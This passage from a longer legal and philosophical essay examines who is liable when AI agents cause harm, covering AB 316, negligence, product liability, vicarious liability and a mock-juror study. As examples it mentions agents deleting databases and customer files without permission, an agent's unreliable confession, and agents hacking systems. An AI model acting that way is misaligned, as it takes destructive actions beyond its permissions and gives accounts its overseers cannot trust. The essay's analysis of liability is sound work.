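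Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of a fair die chooses the probabilities, not the particular rolls, and is responsible for that choice. So randomness shifts responsibility from the particular output to the design, which contradicts step 6. In Hilbert's example, rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage, and a clear warning might shift responsibility to the user. He gives the chance as 0.01%, which is right for five sixes, but the chance of five of any number is about 0.08%, so an accurate warning would have to give the higher figure.

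Tracing intentions doesn't work well for many of these accidents because they resulted from things nobody thought about. PocketOS didn't intend to leave an agent a way to delete its database. Such an oversight is blameworthy when someone should have noticed it, so foreseeability matters more than intention here. Every output, harmful or not, also has human intentions behind it, so finding them doesn't show who was at fault. Hilbert himself says that it is still difficult to divide responsibility among many contributors and to prove fault inside an opaque model.

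Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want agentic systems to keep records that link each component's effects to the party behind it. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | the same events without that party's decisions)

A party is responsible only if a reasonably informed person in its role should have foreseen the harm, and its share is then proportional to κ. A party therefore cannot escape responsibility by not running tests. Any responsibility not assigned this way goes to institutions that could have closed that gap, such as those that set standards.

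The formula has the same weakness as the but-for test. The two administrators who separately gave an agent a deletion credential would each have a κ of zero, so neither would get any share, however careless they were. The formula also ignores how reasonable each party's conduct was. If a deletion required decisions by the developer, the integrator and the operator, and each could have foreseen it, they get equal shares even if one was reckless and the others took sensible precautions.

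Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe κ directly and that people have to judge what was foreseeable. In their example, a monitor calculates a 51% risk of failure when a web-browsing agent enters a misdirected search. They attribute this to the developer of the search skill for not setting limits on it, but that is their judgement and not part of the monitor's calculation. The records would still be useful because they could show, for example, whether anyone at PocketOS had ever seen a list of the token's permissions.

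### Blaming the model

The other half of step 6 places responsibility on the model. People usually expect whoever is to blame to explain what they did, make up for it, and perhaps accept punishment.

A model can produce an explanation, but it may be no more reliable than the confession from PocketOS's agent. An apology doesn't commit the model to anything, and it won't affect the next session unless someone saves the apology or changes the model.

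The model also has no money to compensate anyone. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) notes that the law already holds corporations responsible, and suggests that it might sometimes be useful to treat an AI agent similarly. People might have to buy insurance before letting an agent speak in public. But a corporation has its own assets, while an agent's owner would have to pay its premiums. The proposal is also for agents that have become unique through experience, whereas many current agents run on the same trained network.

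Sparrow considers several ways to punish a machine, including docking its wages, restricting its movements and destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. People would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the machine if it later turned out to be innocent. But if machines could suffer like that, sending them to war would be no better than sending human soldiers. A developer can retrain a model after an accident, which may well prevent another one, but this repairs the model without punishing it.

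Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices but can't fully understand their moral significance. He thinks it is hard to hold the adults responsible because they don't control what the children do. But this example seems to count against him, because adults who arm children and send them to fight are to blame for doing so, even if they can't predict whom a child will shoot.

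Blaming the model also benefits the people who would otherwise have to answer for the harm. Danaher discusses "agency laundering", a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) for hiding one's responsibility by delegating a decision. Their example is Facebook, whose automated system had helped advertisers target antisemites. Facebook promised changes but cited the system's complexity to deny responsibility for what had already happened. Yet it controlled the system and made money from the advertisements.

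A company that blames its coding agent can similarly keep the money it saved by not having the agent's work reviewed, while its customers bear the loss. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

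## How the law divides liability among developer, operator and user

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section began as a bill called AB 316. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. Step 6 of the case for blaming the model is therefore not a defence in a California civil case.

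### Intervening causes

The argument that AB 316 rules out depends on an old doctrine that a later event can break the chain between a person's carelessness and the harm, so that the careless person isn't liable. If a builder leaves a trench uncovered and a pedestrian falls in at night, the builder is liable. If a stranger deliberately throws the pedestrian in, a court may decide that the stranger's act replaced the builder's carelessness as the legal cause. Lawyers call any later contribution an intervening cause, and one that breaks the chain a superseding cause. A superseding cause usually has to be independent of what the defendant did and hard to foresee. One example is the act of Hart and Honoré's second person, who pours petrol on a dying fire.

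A company could argue that its agent is in the same position as that stranger. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, reports that nobody had yet tested this "autonomy defense" in court. Defendants in AI cases had relied on other arguments, such as free speech or the plaintiff's failure to prove carelessness. The defence that California abolished might therefore have failed anyway.

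In the Assembly's example of how AB 316 applies, a company sells navigation software for self-driving cars after skipping tests of how it handles road closures. A car reaches an unmarked closure, speeds up and hits a pedestrian. AB 316 only stops the company from arguing that the software accelerated the car on its own. The pedestrian still has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the injury.

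The enacted text expressly lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. It doesn't support the objection from TechNet, an industry group, that the bill would create strict liability (liability even without carelessness) and remove arguments about foreseeability.

But that exception makes the ban hard to apply. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill is meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the text still allows evidence about foreseeability. The most sensible reading is probably that a company can't argue "the agent chose to delete the files", but can argue that nobody in its position could have foreseen that kind of harm.

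The section also doesn't mention randomness, so a defendant might argue that an output was a chance event rather than an autonomous one. A judge would probably treat this as the same defence in different words. Even if the judge didn't, the defendant would be describing a risk it had chosen to take.

The section may not cover tool providers, because a company can provide a tool without having developed, modified or used the AI. In a case like the PocketOS deletion, Railway could perhaps still argue that someone else's agent was an intervening cause. It would then have to explain why it could not have foreseen a deletion request, given that it accepts them.

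### A trading program and a chatbot

Two earlier rulings dealt with software that did something its owner hadn't expected. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. A fault in Quoine's systems had left the exchange with almost no current prices. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

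Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no human at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had told them to. It therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the extreme price as a fallback for when market data ran out, but had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake, so Quoine lost. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, saying the court should consider what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

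A language model can also be deterministic, giving the same output every time for the same input, but its developer's knowledge would still be less informative than that of B2C2's programmer. The programmer had written the rule that set the price, while nobody at a model's developer writes a rule about a particular customer's files. The developer may well know how often the model deletes things without permission, and a court could ask about that whether or not the output was random.

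In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, the tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In the tribunal's summary, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate, and that it owed Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

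The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot produced its answer. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy because Moffatt dealt with only one company. Agentic systems often involve several companies, and the injured person may not have dealt with any of them.

### Negligence

Suppose a wedding photographer, Marta, pays a small storage company to keep her pictures. An employee there asks a coding agent to free up space on a server. The agent deletes a folder containing her only copies of a summer's wedding pictures, and she has to refund her clients $100,000. The storage company is the operator and its employee is the user. An integrator built the agent on a developer's model.

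Marta could sue any of these companies for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused a foreseeable loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

Courts don't apply this test mechanically, but it shows the limits of negligence law. Suppose the storage company uses the three-action agent at T = 1, and any deletion would cost a customer $100,000. For $5 a run, an employee could check the agent's actions and catch every mistake. The chance of a deletion is 0.59% per run, so the expected loss is $590 per run, and skipping a $5 check is careless.

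If the developer retrains the model and lowers the score of "delete" from 0 to −5, the chance of deletion falls to about 1 in 25,000 and the expected loss to $4, so the company can reasonably skip the $5 check. But if the company runs the agent 25,000 times a year, the agent will still destroy about one customer's files a year, and that customer can't recover anything in negligence. Hawthorne raises the same problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questioning whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. The problem grows as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining accidents will be nobody's fault.

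Marta can sue the storage company for breach of contract, but she has no contract with the integrator or the developer. Suing them in negligence may also be difficult, because many American courts don't allow negligence claims between strangers over purely financial losses, and it is unsettled whether deleting a file counts as damaging property.

### Product liability

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace the reasoning behind this rule to *Escola*, a 1944 California case in which a Coca-Cola bottle broke in a waitress's hand. Justice Traynor argued that the manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the expense among its customers as "a cost of doing business".

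As with bad bottles, a manufacturer can expect a few harmful outputs without knowing which they will be. But a bad bottle differs physically from the good ones, while the model that deleted Marta's pictures is the same one that works properly on other runs. So a court would probably look for a defect in the design, such as letting an agent delete customers' folders without asking. In many US states, Marta would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. An approval step would be an obvious candidate, but it would be much harder to show that the developer could have trained a better model.

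Courts haven't settled whether AI models are products. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, complains that developers take advantage of this uncertainty. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective.

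The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply product liability to AI systems across the country. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. According to the text on Congress.wiki, a plaintiff wouldn't have to prove an alternative design if the product's design was manifestly unreasonable. A court could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, which would help a plaintiff who can't inspect the model.

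Under the bill, a company that deploys someone else's AI could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without permission. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that the company could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent. The storage company might therefore be dismissed from a product claim, although its permissions and missing backups were probably the easiest things to fix.

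A 2024 European Union directive settled whether AI is a product by treating software, including AI systems, as one. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Because people sue companies under national law, claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

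The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence the court ordered it to produce, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

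Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for data they used professionally. Marta would get nothing for her wedding pictures, and neither would a company in PocketOS's position. If the folder had held pictures of Marta's own children, she could sue the integrator as the maker of the agent, and perhaps the developer as the maker of a defective component. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the directive allows joint and several liability, so she could recover the full amount from either if both were liable.

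### The agent as an employee

If a technician at the storage company had carelessly deleted Marta's pictures, the company would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised the technician well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Nguyen and colleagues set out an argument for extending it to AI. A company can't escape liability by blaming an employee's independent decisions, so it shouldn't be able to escape liability by replacing the employee with an AI agent, because the law would then reward companies for the replacement.

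Vicarious liability can considerably change the result of a case. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which brought the employer's total to 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. The injured person could therefore recover the whole award from the employer.

One obstacle to treating a model like an employee is that an employer is liable for the employee's wrongdoing, and a model can't be negligent in law because it isn't a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the storage company is liable only for its own negligence.

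Courts could instead compare the agent's output with what a competent technician would have done. A technician who deleted a customer's folder without asking would be careless, so the company would have to pay if its agent did the same. This would cover the one deletion in 25,000 that is not covered by negligence, because the comparison applies to the deletion itself rather than the company's precautions.

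It would still be unclear who the employer is. In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the same company develops and deploys the AI. In Marta's case, the storage company gave the agent its task and access, but the developer trained the model and can retrain it. Courts often identify an employer by asking who controls the work, and here each company controls part of it.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

The law has long had rules for things, such as animals, that can cause harm but can't pay for it. Traditionally, someone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous, though some places, including California, have dropped that requirement for bites. An operator whose agent has already deleted a customer's files would be like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone, because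 both have reason to know of the danger.

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have developed the comparison into a "canine agentic framework", which grades AI systems by how dangerous and how domesticated they are. The examples come from the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* and Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026).

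| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear owner** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot. The owner fixes mistakes and compensates people. | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients. The owner is liable and faces closer regulation. |
| **No clear owner** | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have modified. Usually nobody is liable, unless a creator was malicious or extremely careless. | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents. There may be nobody to sue. |

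A strength of this proposal is that it grades the whole system, not just the model. Weinstock says access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, and the same is true of access to Marta's folder. The storage company's agent would count as a pit bull if it could delete customers' files and as a Pomeranian if it could only read them. If pit bull owners were strictly liable, the company would have to pay Marta however careful it had been.

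Weinstock defines "domesticated" as a system's relationship to a responsible party, or how far anyone can control it, but these are different things. A system can have an obvious owner and still be badly controlled. Farrar compares the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the work of wolves, but everyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's. Under the traditional rules, someone whose captive wolf escapes may well have to pay for what it does next. The law should likewise still treat an agent as owned after its owner loses control of it.

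The framework is more convincing for agents that nobody can trace. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent that doesn't carry something like a dog collar identifying its owner. He also mentions giving AI systems some form of legal personhood, like a corporation's, so that people could sue them, though the systems would again need assets or insurance.

Animal law gives little guidance on dividing liability between the companies that produce an agent. It mostly puts liability on the keeper, who corresponds to the operator, and has no close equivalent of a developer that trains an agent's behaviour and can change it after the sale.

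Others would make the developer strictly liable instead. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would do this by applying the rule for unusually hazardous activities to developers of the most powerful systems, but only for catastrophic harm. Marta's loss, though serious for her, would be far too small to qualify.

### Contracts

Contracts can change who finally pays. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid over some period. If the storage company's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, Marta might get a few hundred dollars. If she recovers more, the storage company's contract with the integrator may similarly limit how much the company can claim back. The company may even have promised to reimburse the integrator for claims by third parties.

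The Future of Life Institute says that AI developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or repair the model. This complaint is fair when a hidden tendency of the model causes the harm. It is less persuasive if the firm switched off an approval step, because the firm was then in the best position to prevent the loss.

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so the integrator can't use its terms with the storage company to defeat a claim by Marta, who never saw them. The EU directive goes further and prevents companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person under its rules.

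### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress safety requires that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable under existing law. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when no person meant the agent to break in.

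Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to close that gap (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley said it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

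This bill is more relevant to the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests than to Marta's case. The storage company had given the agent permission to delete files on its server, so the deletion probably wasn't hacking.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act could help Marta more. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. If the final text covered financial losses like Marta's, she could recover damages for the one deletion in 25,000. The law professor Paul Ohm also urged strict liability for developers at Hawley's hearing, though he thought existing state tort law was flexible enough to deal with many cases.

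Congress could also override state laws such as AB 316. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June 2026 House draft, released by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The draft's wording would determine whether that includes AB 316, which covers users as well as developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would displace only state laws that conflict with it and would let states adopt stronger protections.

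Congress appears to have passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) still finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Colorado has passed a narrower law, which takes effect in January 2027. Under it, when an automated system contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts will divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame.

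### Dividing Marta's loss

In a negligence case, a jury may have to give each party a percentage of the fault. There is no formula for this, but these invented figures show how the shares might change with the facts:

| What happened | Marta | Storage company | Integrator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The storage company switched off the approval step and broke a promise to keep backups | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
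| The integrator advertised that the agent could not delete customers' files | 0% | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| The developer's tests had shown frequent deletions, and it warned nobody | 0% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| The agent had no approval step, the storage company kept no backups, and Marta ignored advice to keep a copy | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

The model's output is the same in every row. If all three companies had taken reasonable care, there would be no fault to divide among them, and Marta would need one of the other routes.

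The percentages don't determine what Marta receives. Suppose the last row applies, she can sue both companies, and the storage company has gone bankrupt. US states have different rules about who bears the missing share:

| Rule | What Marta recovers |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $30,000 |
| Any defendant at fault may have to pay everything except Marta's share | $90,000 |
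| The same, but only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $30,000 |
| Marta and the integrator split the bankrupt company's share in proportion to their own fault | $75,000 |
| A victim with any fault gets nothing | $0 |

The second rule is joint and several liability. California applies it to financial losses, so the integrator there would owe Marta $90,000. AB 316 lets the integrator present evidence that the storage company was more at fault, but that evidence wouldn't reduce the $90,000. It would only support a claim for reimbursement from the storage company, which has no money.

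### When jurors blame the AI

None of these calculations includes the model, but jurors may still blame it. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about a $100,000 loss. Someone had used generative AI in every story, but in two of the four nothing showed that the AI had contributed to the loss. In one story, which is close to Marta's case, two neighbouring businesses share a server. One owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix a slow website, and the agent deletes the other owner's order records to free up space.

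In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that developed and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. They gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 usable records (24.9%), and in 37.1% of those about the deleted orders. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame. Another gave the AI 35%, but reasoned that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

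In the second phase, participants learned that the AI wasn't a legal person and had to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 records (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim rather than the company. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If participants had thought of the AI as the company's product or employee, they might have been expected to move its share to the company.

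That figure may overstate the effect, because someone who removes the AI and scales up everyone else's share in proportion also gives the victim and the user a little more. In one such record, the victim's share rose from 10% to 12%, the company's from 40% to 47% and the user's from 35% to 41%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, extra blame went to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 records (27%). Another participant started from the same figures but raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%. In a state that deducts the victim's share from damages, the victim's maximum recovery would fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

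Even the 27% may be somewhat too high, because people often change their answers when asked twice, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault again with the AI still on the list. The participants also didn't deliberate together, as real jurors do, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Since one company both developed and deployed the AI in every story, the results don't show how jurors would divide fault among a developer, an integrator and an operator.

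AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but a juror may still see the deletion as the agent's own doing and assign the company too little of the fault, even if the company's lawyers never suggest it.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, they taught some participants rules under which a small change in fault would greatly change the payment. Among those participants, only 10 of 258 records crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't learned the rules.

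The proposal would protect Marta if jurors moved the agent's share of the fault to a bankrupt storage company, because she could still collect from the integrator if it was also at fault. It wouldn't help if they moved the share to her. To prevent that, the law would have to assign the agent's share to a company before the jury divided the rest, as courts do when they add an employee's fault to the employer's.
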